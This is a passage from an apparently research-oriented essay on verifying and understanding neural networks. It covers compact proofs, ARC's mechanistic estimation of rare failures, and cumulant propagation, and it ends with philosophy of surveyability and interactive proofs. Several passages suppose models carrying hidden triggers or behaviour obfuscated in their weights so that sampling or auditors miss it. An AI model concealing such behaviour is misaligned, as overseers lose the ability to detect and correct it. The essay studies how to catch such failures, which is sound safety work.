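A real network may behave much as in the second column, but a proof has to use the last column unless it includes a reason the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason. They suggest researchers might have to replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, and the resulting arguments would no longer be proofs.

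### Clock arithmetic and permutations

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU layer, which is the hardest part of a transformer to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with a ReLU layer of 512 units. These networks add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where $40 + 30 = 11$. Earlier researchers had worked out how the networks represent numbers as angles around a circle. They knew that the ReLU layer doubles an angle, but had checked this only by running every input.

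Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$ and a frequency $k$, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{relu}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each unit supplies the area of one rectangle, and together the rectangles estimate the area under a curve. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so a narrow rectangle has only a small error. Adding up the possible errors takes one pass through the units and gives a bound that holds for every pair of inputs.

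In the main network, the short proof shows that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error, found by running every input, is only 3% to 5%. The proof can't account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. It also covers only one part of the calculation, so it doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks it studied combine two permutations of five objects, such as "swap the first two" and "move everything one place to the left", into the single permutation that has the same effect. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 input pairs. Two earlier teams had published inconsistent explanations for this same task, the ones that Ayonrinde and Jaburi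 cite.

The new explanation describes an idealised network with so much symmetry that its output favours the right answer by the same margin for every pair of inputs. Running this network once is enough to find the margin. The proof then puts an upper bound on how far the real network can differ from the idealised one, and counts the pairs for which this difference is smaller than the margin.

Across 100 networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but the average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4% because the bound was 0% for about half of them. A proof based on one of the older explanations, which says that each unit treats certain sets of permutations alike, gave a bound of 0% every time.

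When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many lacked part of the structure in the explanation. The average guarantee among the 55 networks without such defects was 91.7%. Causal interventions had been less revealing. The team that proposed the older explanation had used these tests to support it, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same tests on a network that explanation could not fit.

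### Attempts on language models

People wrote all these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a recipe that could work for any model. The recipe starts with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations of many layers with a single list of features. It uses the rule for error growth given above, and bounds the new error at each layer by treating the features as if they acted separately.

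The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They got useful bounds for single ReLU layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model. A large part of the error comes from several features acting on the same unit. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the features' total effect on a unit. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description, so better crosscoders may tighten the bounds.

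In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked how far such descriptions can differ from the model when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. They used a verifier to compute an upper bound on the difference at each layer of GPT-2. The bound was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. Loose bounds alone don't explain the growth, because deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger differences in later layers.

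Training the description with verification in mind cut the certified difference at layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could not guarantee that more than two or three of the 20 features most active on a sentence would stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think the model itself may be the cause, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

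These guarantees hold one layer at a time. Carrying the set of possible activations through the whole model makes the set too large to be useful. Ladner and Althoff propose certifying each block of the model separately and then checking that every possible output of one block falls within the range certified for the next. They have not yet managed this for GPT-2. At layer 6, for example, the certified range was about five times too small.

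### Is a short proof a good measure of understanding?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly for evaluating explanations, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity and require precise, falsifiable claims. Their main criticism is that the method does not reward unification. An explanation that covers ten behaviours with the same few parts gets no credit for this if researchers write a separate proof for each behaviour. The method also measures simplicity by the number of operations, which is only one possible measure.

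That number also depends on the proof system and the skill of the person who writes the proof, as the speed-up results in logic show. A clever lemma can shorten a proof without adding to our understanding of the network. The biggest saving in the ladder, from $2^{47}$ to $2^{25}$ operations, is largely of this kind, because it relies on a property of averages that holds for every transformer with one attention layer and no ReLUs, whatever it has learned. The next step is the first to use the discovery that these networks pay more attention to larger numbers. It saves a further factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee from 0.953 to 0.702. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their longer proofs contain little about what the model is doing.

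A fairer test would compare two explanations of the same network and let both use the same general mathematics, as Wu and colleagues did. Even then, a success is more informative than a failure. A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation captures what matters for accuracy. A vacuous bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, but it can also mean that the proof relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions or that ruling out harmless noise took too much computation. Wu and colleagues accept that the older explanation they tested was partly right, even though it scored 0% on every network.

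A short proof that a network is accurate also doesn't show that we fully understand its causal workings. There is a very short proof that the network that finds the larger of two numbers is always right, but the explanation that it copies the larger number fails under interventions. To test for complete causal understanding, the proof would have to bound the explanation's errors under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

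## What can be guaranteed when a proof costs too much?

When nobody can afford a proof, the usual substitute is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. Someone who sees no failures in $n$ trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. If it were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. A bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean trials, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion.

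Testing on random inputs works for a network of any size, however many inputs it accepts, and can give much tighter bounds than a proof. The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers were right on 99.92% of inputs, but the cubic proof guaranteed only 95.3%. Testing ten thousand random inputs would produce about eight errors, few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99.8%.

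A large laboratory could run even three billion trials. A model with $10^{12}$ parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so three billion replies of 500 tokens would take $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is less than 1% of the computation used to train Grok 4. A bound of one in a trillion would take six times as much computation as that training run, and something would also have to judge all the replies.

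The more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution of inputs that the trials came from. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain string of 20 random letters. Random testing will almost certainly miss the string, and the bound on failures among ordinary prompts will still be correct. But anyone who knows the string can make the model fail every time.

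### Estimates deduced from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, hopes to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple training scheme in which a second program, the detector, decides whether a model's output is catastrophic. One process searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while another adjusts the model to make them as unlikely as possible. Both need to know the current probability of a catastrophe, and sampling stops being useful once catastrophes are too rare to appear in the samples.

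Suppose we learn from the detector's weights that it reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and from the model's weights that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Someone who knew nothing about the conditions would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see one catastrophe. With this insight, about three million are enough for a rough estimate, a million for each condition. (Very rough, since a condition that holds once in a million inputs often fails to appear in a million samples. A hundred million samples per condition would measure each rate to within about 10%, and would still be over three billion times cheaper than $10^{18}$.)

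This estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three hold at once. This barely changes how often each condition holds, but the probability of a catastrophe is now about $10^{-9}$, a billion times higher than the estimate. Three million samples would not include the trigger 99.7% of the time. Being confident that the conditions are independent therefore requires knowing how the model works.

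Such estimates are called mechanistic if they never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The three-condition estimate is only partly mechanistic, because it still uses samples to measure how often each condition holds. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, extends the rule to parts of a network. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic method cannot assume they are correlated in general.

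The same essay illustrates the rule with a problem about whole numbers. Each number has a value of $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to $2^{30}$. Suppose that the values of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40. Sampling puts the average at $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic method might assume that the two values are equally common and that each number's value is independent of the others. The unchecked numbers then add nothing to the estimated total, so its estimate of the average is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is only about 0.00003 away from zero, while an average over 1,000 samples is typically off by 0.03.

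### The matching sampling principle

The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. It concerns a network $M_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, whose input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The task is to estimate the average output over random $x$ for a given $c$. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant times the length of $\theta$, such that $G$ meets three requirements for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

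1. It takes at most a constant times as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

3. It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has to match the accuracy of averaging 10,000 runs in about the time those runs would take.

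An earlier version of the principle left out the context, so an explanation could satisfy it by stating the average output, which the estimator would copy without using anything about the network's structure. Random contexts prevent this because the correct estimate depends on the context. A context of 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ possible values, far too many for an explanation the size of the network to list an answer for each. The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts because a context might itself encode a program, and no explanation written beforehand could cover the hardest possible program.

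The argument for the principle is that whenever a simple mechanistic estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, something must explain the difference. Take the circuit $(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3)$, where each input is on half the time. Treating the two brackets as independent gives a probability of $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$ that the output is on. The correct probability is $\tfrac18$, because the output is on whenever all three inputs are on. The explanation is that both brackets contain $x_2$, and taking this into account can correct the estimate.

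Sometimes a circuit has little structure to explain. Suppose one with 100 inputs depends on only ten of them, and outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation can identify the ten inputs, but the estimator still has to try the combinations. Its answer is exact if it has time for all 1,024. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest output 1, and its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. Because such cases leave little room for improvement, the principle is limited to matching sampling. The Center expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

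### An explanation found at the cost of training

The principle as stated has little practical use, because it is only a claim that an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a second version. For every training process, there should be an explaining process that runs alongside it, uses the same random choices, and takes at most a constant times as long. If explaining a model took as many operations as training it, the total would double. For a model like Grok 4, that means about $10^{27}$ operations instead of $5 \times 10^{26}$, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

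This version averages the error over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts, so it could hold even if the estimate for one model were badly wrong. The estimator also can't check the explanation. Suppose a training process tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The explaining process can record that the network is an outlier, but there may be no short way to prove this to someone who did not watch. The Center thinks a version with checkable explanations would take longer to run, by a factor of up to the size of $\theta$, which is a trillion for a network with $10^{12}$ parameters. A developer that ran both processes might reasonably trust the result, but a regulator would have to trust the developer.

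### How cumulant propagation works

The strongest result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers like the XOR network. Each layer has $n$ units, and the weights and inputs are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate one such network's average output over all inputs from its weights.

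Their method describes how the activations in each layer are distributed, then works out what the next layer does to that distribution. For a single ReLU this is easy. If its input has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40\sigma$. With more layers, we also need to know how the units vary together. Consider a small network with one random input $x$, of mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

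$$U = \mathrm{relu}(x), \qquad V = \mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad y = \mathrm{relu}(U - V).$$

Since $U - V = x$, the true average of $y$ is 0.40. A method that doesn't use this equality has to estimate the spread of $U - V$ from information about $U$ and $V$.

| What the method tracks | Standard deviation of $U - V$ | Estimated average of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.83 | 0.33 |
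| Means, variances and covariance | 1 | 0.40 |

The estimate in the second row is too low because it ignores the relationship between $U$ and $V$, each of which is zero whenever the other is positive. Including the covariance corrects this, but the result can still be wrong for other networks. If the last unit were $\mathrm{relu}(U + V - 1)$, its true average would be 0.167, but the same method would give 0.153 because it treats $U + V$ as Gaussian when its distribution is lopsided.

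Means and covariances are the first two kinds of cumulant, a series of numbers that summarise a distribution. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The full method chooses a maximum order $K$ and proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. The means are 0, the variances are 1, and all the others are 0.
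2. At each multiplication by weights, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones by an exact rule. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. At each ReLU, it replaces the function with a polynomial chosen to fit best where the unit's input usually lies. It then calculates the cumulants of the outputs up to order $K$ and drops the smaller terms.
4. After the last layer, it returns the means.

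Two different units in a wide random network are only weakly related, so terms that combine them shrink as the network gets wider. Terms that involve the same unit several times do not shrink, so Wu and colleagues handle them separately. When $K$ is odd, they also track one extra total from the next order up. When they left out these corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width.

### How much better than sampling is it?

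With the corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. Sampling needs on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, because it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs and each run multiplies by several tables of $n^2$ weights. Wu and colleagues proved that their method can reach the same error with on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, $n$ times fewer, if it stores the cumulants more compactly. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough $\varepsilon$, and polynomials in place of ReLUs. It also concerns the average error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

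The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get the correct averages. At a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling with the same computation by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method was often slower than sampling in actual running time because the code had not been optimised.

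Its results on rare events matter more for safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing the test. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. If none passed, the $3/n$ rule would show only that the probability was below about one in 1,900. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives for probabilities almost a hundred times lower.

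The method can also train networks, because gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the estimate directly. In a small test, the researchers trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with sixteen. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. The researchers hope such training could steer a model away from a dangerous event that never occurs in the training data.

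*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports mechanistic methods for several other random problems, none of which involves anything learned. One is estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Counting those assignments exactly is #P-complete for formulas in general, but typical random formulas evidently allow good estimates without an exact count, much as typical linear programs are easy for the simplex method.

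### A contest open to sampling

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited the public to improve on these methods. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, expected the best programs to be mechanistic but allowed any method, including sampling.

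| | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width | Budget in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 65,000 |

In the first phase, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one entry that runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs instead of random ones. It scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on a measure that also rewards saving computation.

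This is an unsurprising setback for cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, raised to the power $K$. At a ratio of 1/8, each additional order helps much less than at 1/64, the ratio in their four-layer experiments. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

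The score can't show whether a program is mechanistic, so the contest also has prizes for the most useful ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave these prizes to the Center's discretion and give less weight to methods that rely heavily on sampling or on finely tuned constants.

### "Mechanistic" has no formal definition

Deciding whether a method is mechanistic takes discretion because nobody has defined the term formally. The matching sampling principle would be trivial if it didn't require a mechanistic method, since sampling itself satisfies the conditions on running time and error. Forbidding random numbers wouldn't work as a definition, because a mechanistic method may choose at random which parts of a network to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the other parts are similar. The Alignment Research Center replies that its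 researchers agree well enough about particular cases for the principle to guide their work. That may be enough for research, but a regulator could not use the word in a rule without a way to tell which methods qualify.

For about six months the Center pursued a possible substitute, as Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December. The squared error of sampling after $N$ runs is proportional to $1/N$. Added up over every $N$, this gives

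$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots,$$

which grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which requires it to be slightly better than sampling. If so, they could have looked for estimators with a finite total, a property that is easy to state precisely, and hoped that these would turn out to be mechanistic.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the main conjecture is very likely false too, though disproving it may require an assumption about which problems are hard. The matching sampling principle still stands, because it requires only that a method do as well as sampling. Finite error would have been an imperfect test of whether a method is mechanistic anyway, since methods that just run a network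 on evenly spread inputs often achieve it too.

### Estimates that fail without warning

Mechanistic estimates take less computation than proofs because they rest on heuristic assumptions, such as independence, that nobody has proved for the case at hand. The proofs about small transformers had to allow for all the unexplained noise pointing in the worst direction, while a heuristic estimate can assume that it doesn't.

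The estimate about prime factors made two such assumptions: that the two values are about equally common, and that they are unrelated. The first was proved long ago. The Alignment Research Center described the second as unproved but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean-checked proof of that hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026, therefore justifies the estimate. The hypothesis implies only that the total stays about as small as random values would make it, but the estimate needs nothing more. Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, so a heuristic assumption can be right long before anyone can prove it.

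Heuristic assumptions can also fail. The Center replies that when one does, there is always a structural reason that an explanation can include. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. The principle is obviously true for the circuit with the shared input, but it is a conjecture for networks in general.

Even if the reply is correct, a practical problem remains. A proof that leaves out an important fact about a network gives a weak or vacuous bound, so the reader knows that something is missing, but a heuristic estimate that leaves out the same fact can give a precise and badly wrong number. In the example with three conditions, a reader could not tell from the estimate of $10^{-18}$ that a trigger had raised the true probability to $10^{-9}$. The estimate also has no stated confidence level, unlike the $3/n$ bound.

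### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are close to Gaussian, and low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation. Training can make a few specific high-order cumulants important, but a network has too many high-order cumulants to track them all. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task of explaining trained networks to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The explanation might identify which high-order cumulants to track, or describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw.

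The Center has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final layer of weights. Little else of this step has been worked out. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

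Another gap is that no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. The proposed solution is to learn about the inputs from samples but analyze the model mechanistically. For example, if inputs came from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean, one could estimate the mean from samples, then deduce the model's average output. The justification is that training may have shaped the model to look good on the examples its developers saw, while the world's data wasn't shaped to make the model look good. This seems reasonable for ordinary users but not for people who choose prompts to cause failures, so the adversarial search for inputs would still be necessary.

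Most cryptographers believe that a program's workings can be scrambled beyond feasible reading. If a network's weights could hide a behaviour in this way, no estimator that starts from the finished weights could reliably find it. In response, the Alignment Research Center proposes following the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. A developer could do this for its own models, but an auditor who receives only the finished weights would need a record of the training run and some reason to believe that the record is genuine.

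## Is it understanding if no person can survey it?

A developer and an auditor can differ in what they are able to do in practice, and perhaps also in what counts as understanding for them. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this in the late 1970s, after a computer helped prove the four color theorem and no person could check its part of the proof.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. As Secco and Pereira explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), the proof supposes that some map needs a fifth colour and considers the smallest such map. This map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. But a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest, so no map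 needs a fifth colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought that a list of four arrangements was enough, and nobody found his mistake for eleven years. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand, and used a computer to work through them.

Appel recalled that people over forty in an early audience did not believe a proof by computer could be correct, while those under forty did not believe 700 pages of hand calculation could be.

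Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. In his view, a traditional proof convinces people, can be written in formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and verify it. The four-colour proof isn't surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept the calculations because they trust the computer, based on experience with machines. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew partly by experiment.

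Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A difficult argument doesn't become a different kind of argument because a colleague can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that trust in a calculation is partly empirical but denied that this was new, since it is equally true of calculations by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on experience, but thought that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Others later wrote the whole proof in formal logic, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists it among the theorems that computers have checked down to the basic rules of logic. Such checking removes most doubts about bugs but doesn't make the proof easier to survey.

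O. Bradley Bassler's 2006 distinction between local and global surveyability is more useful for neural networks. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can verify each step, and globally surveyable if someone can see why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally surveyable, since a short paragraph can explain why checking the list of arrangements proves the theorem. In a language model's run, by contrast, a person can check any single multiplication but can't see why all of them together produced the answer.

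### Can people believe a proof that they can't read?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the hope that formal proofs would make software trustworthy. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they explain the proof to colleagues, restate it in their own words, generalise it and use it elsewhere, finding mistakes along the way. A formal proof that a program is correct, they argued, is too long and tedious for this process, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all. They wrote that Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic had shown "what can be done in principle and what cannot be done in practice".

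Richard Lipton gave an example of this social process thirty years later. In *the four color theorem* (2009), he wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he admired Haken's modesty about the result.

Leslie Lamport replied to the 1979 paper in a letter to the editor of the same journal. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations, but that it compared sensible engineering without verification to a kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted.

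For decades, a serious objection to program proofs was how much work they took. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) reports that the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. Langley expects language models to take over most of this work, because once the statement is right, in theory it matters only that a proof exists. That is enough for someone who wants to rely on a program, but knowing why the program works still requires a proof that a person can read.

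### Opacity depends on the agent

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to an agent, originally for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a certain time if the agent does not then know everything in the process that is relevant to knowing its result. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes this knowledge impossible. A model with $10^{12}$ parameters performs about two trillion operations for each token, so a person who did one operation per second would need 63,000 years to follow the choice of a single token. If every operation is relevant, the process is essentially opaque to people, but it is not opaque to a computer that records every operation.

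Humphreys's definition of opacity makes it too easy for a process to count as transparent. A laboratory can record everything in a run and still have no idea why the model gave its answer. In 2021 Claus Beisbart criticised the definition as too narrow and proposed that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. A complete record may not reduce this difficulty at all. Because opacity is a matter of degree under Beisbart's definition, a partial explanation can make a network less opaque.

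Philosophers have since applied these ideas to neural networks. Kathleen Creel distinguished between knowing what algorithm a system carries out, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened on a particular run. Developers of a neural network know a lot about its code and its individual runs, but little about the algorithm that training produced. Eamon Duede has argued that scientists can make discoveries with opaque networks as long as they justify the results in some other way. For example, if a network suggests a conjecture and mathematicians then prove it, the network's opacity doesn't weaken the proof.

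### Is the training recipe the best explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a trained network may have no short description except the recipe that produced it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have a meaningful understanding of a system only if they have a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose.
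2. Networks that perform as well as people on a wide range of tasks must contain a great deal of information about the world.
3. Much of this information can't be compressed. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies these facts.
4. A compact description of the trained network would therefore leave out much of what makes it work.
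5. The architecture, learning rule and objective do have compact descriptions, often in less than 100 lines of code.

They support the third step with attempts to compress image classifiers, which at the time could not easily be shrunk below about 100,000 parameters. A person could not read even these smaller networks.

The recipe is the right explanation for some purposes, such as building a better network or predicting what would change if some of the training data were removed. But it is a poor guide to one finished network. To learn from the recipe whether holding a particular unit at zero would change an answer, a developer would have to repeat the training, which would only recover the weights they already have.

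The same recipe can also produce networks that work differently. For example, 45 of Wu and colleagues' 100 permutation networks lacked part of the expected structure, and the recipe doesn't identify which ones. Also, the recipe is compact only because it refers to the training data without including it.

It is also doubtful that storing incompressible facts makes a network incomprehensible. An encyclopedia can't be reduced to a page, but a page is enough to explain how to look something up, and each entry makes sense by itself. Perhaps a language model similarly combines a long list of facts with a few methods for using them.

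Small networks do sometimes find compact methods. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network first seems only to memorise its training examples and later switches abruptly to a general solution. The network typically becomes simpler when this happens, as measured by the length of its shortest known description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an example in which 5,000 units are connected so regularly that six numbers can describe their activity at any moment. These examples show that the number of weights is a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be, but they don't refute Lillicrap and Kording, because the tasks and networks are much simpler than language.

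### Explanations for machines to read

Even if the shortest explanation of a model is as long as the model, it could still be useful, because its length matters less than how much of it someone has to read to answer a question. For example, a telephone directory sorted by number contains the same information as one sorted by name. But with a billion entries, finding out who has a certain number takes about 30 comparisons in the first and up to a billion in the second.

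A network's weights are like a directory sorted in the wrong order for most questions about safety. An explanation of equal length could put the same information in a better order, and the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle allows explanations about that long. Lillicrap and Kording also allow for such explanations when they suggest that people may never understand a complex trained network but superhuman AI systems might.

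Whether this would be understanding depends on which agent we mean. If complete causal understanding is the ability to answer a stated range of questions within stated limits, a laboratory with such an explanation and a program to search it could have that understanding, even if no employee did. Much like Lipton with the four-colour theorem, an employee who just read the program's answers could be right to believe them, but only because they trusted the source. To rely on more than trust, they would need a way to check each answer.

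### What stronger helpers change

Extra helpers, like faster machines, add little to exhaustive search. Each additional binary input doubles the number of cases to check, so a trillion helpers can cover only about 40 more inputs than one helper can in the same time. A clever helper is more useful if it can find a short proof that a weaker agent can check, but a claim that no input leads to a forbidden output may not have a short proof.

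An interactive proof can get around this problem. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which readers must check without asking questions. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover and chooses some of the questions at random. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives two requirements: an honest prover almost always convinces the checker of a true claim (completeness), and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness).

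Consider an alarm with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that sounds if the first two are both on or the third is on. The formula

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$$

is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't. The prover claims that it sounds for 5 of the 8 possible inputs. The checker can confirm this without trying them all, because it is also possible to put numbers such as 3 and 4 into the formula, even though they mean nothing to the alarm.

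1. The prover adds up $f$ over all values of $x_2$ and $x_3$, leaving $x_1$ open, and sends the result, $2 + x_1$. The checker tries $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$ and gets $2 + 3 = 5$, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random value for $x_1$, say 3. The prover's expression gives 5, so the prover must now show that the remaining sum is 5 when $x_1 = 3$. It adds up $f$ over $x_3$ and sends $1 + 3x_2$. The checker gets $1 + 4 = 5$.
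3. The checker picks 4 for $x_2$, and the expression gives 13. The prover sends $12 - 11x_3$, and the checker gets $12 + 1 = 13$.
4. The checker picks 2 for $x_3$, and the expression gives $-10$. The checker now calculates $f(3, 4, 2) = 12 + 2 - 24 = -10$ directly and accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover had claimed that the answer was 4. It could not send $2 + x_1$, which gives a total of 5, so it would have to send something else, such as the constant 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false expression almost certainly has the wrong value at a random point. At 3, for example, it gives 2 instead of 5. The prover then has to defend another false total, and this repeats until the checker calculates the last value directly and finds the lie. If the checker chooses among $p$ numbers, the chance of missing the lie is at most $3/p$. In practice, both sides keep only remainders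 after division by a large prime to keep the numbers short.

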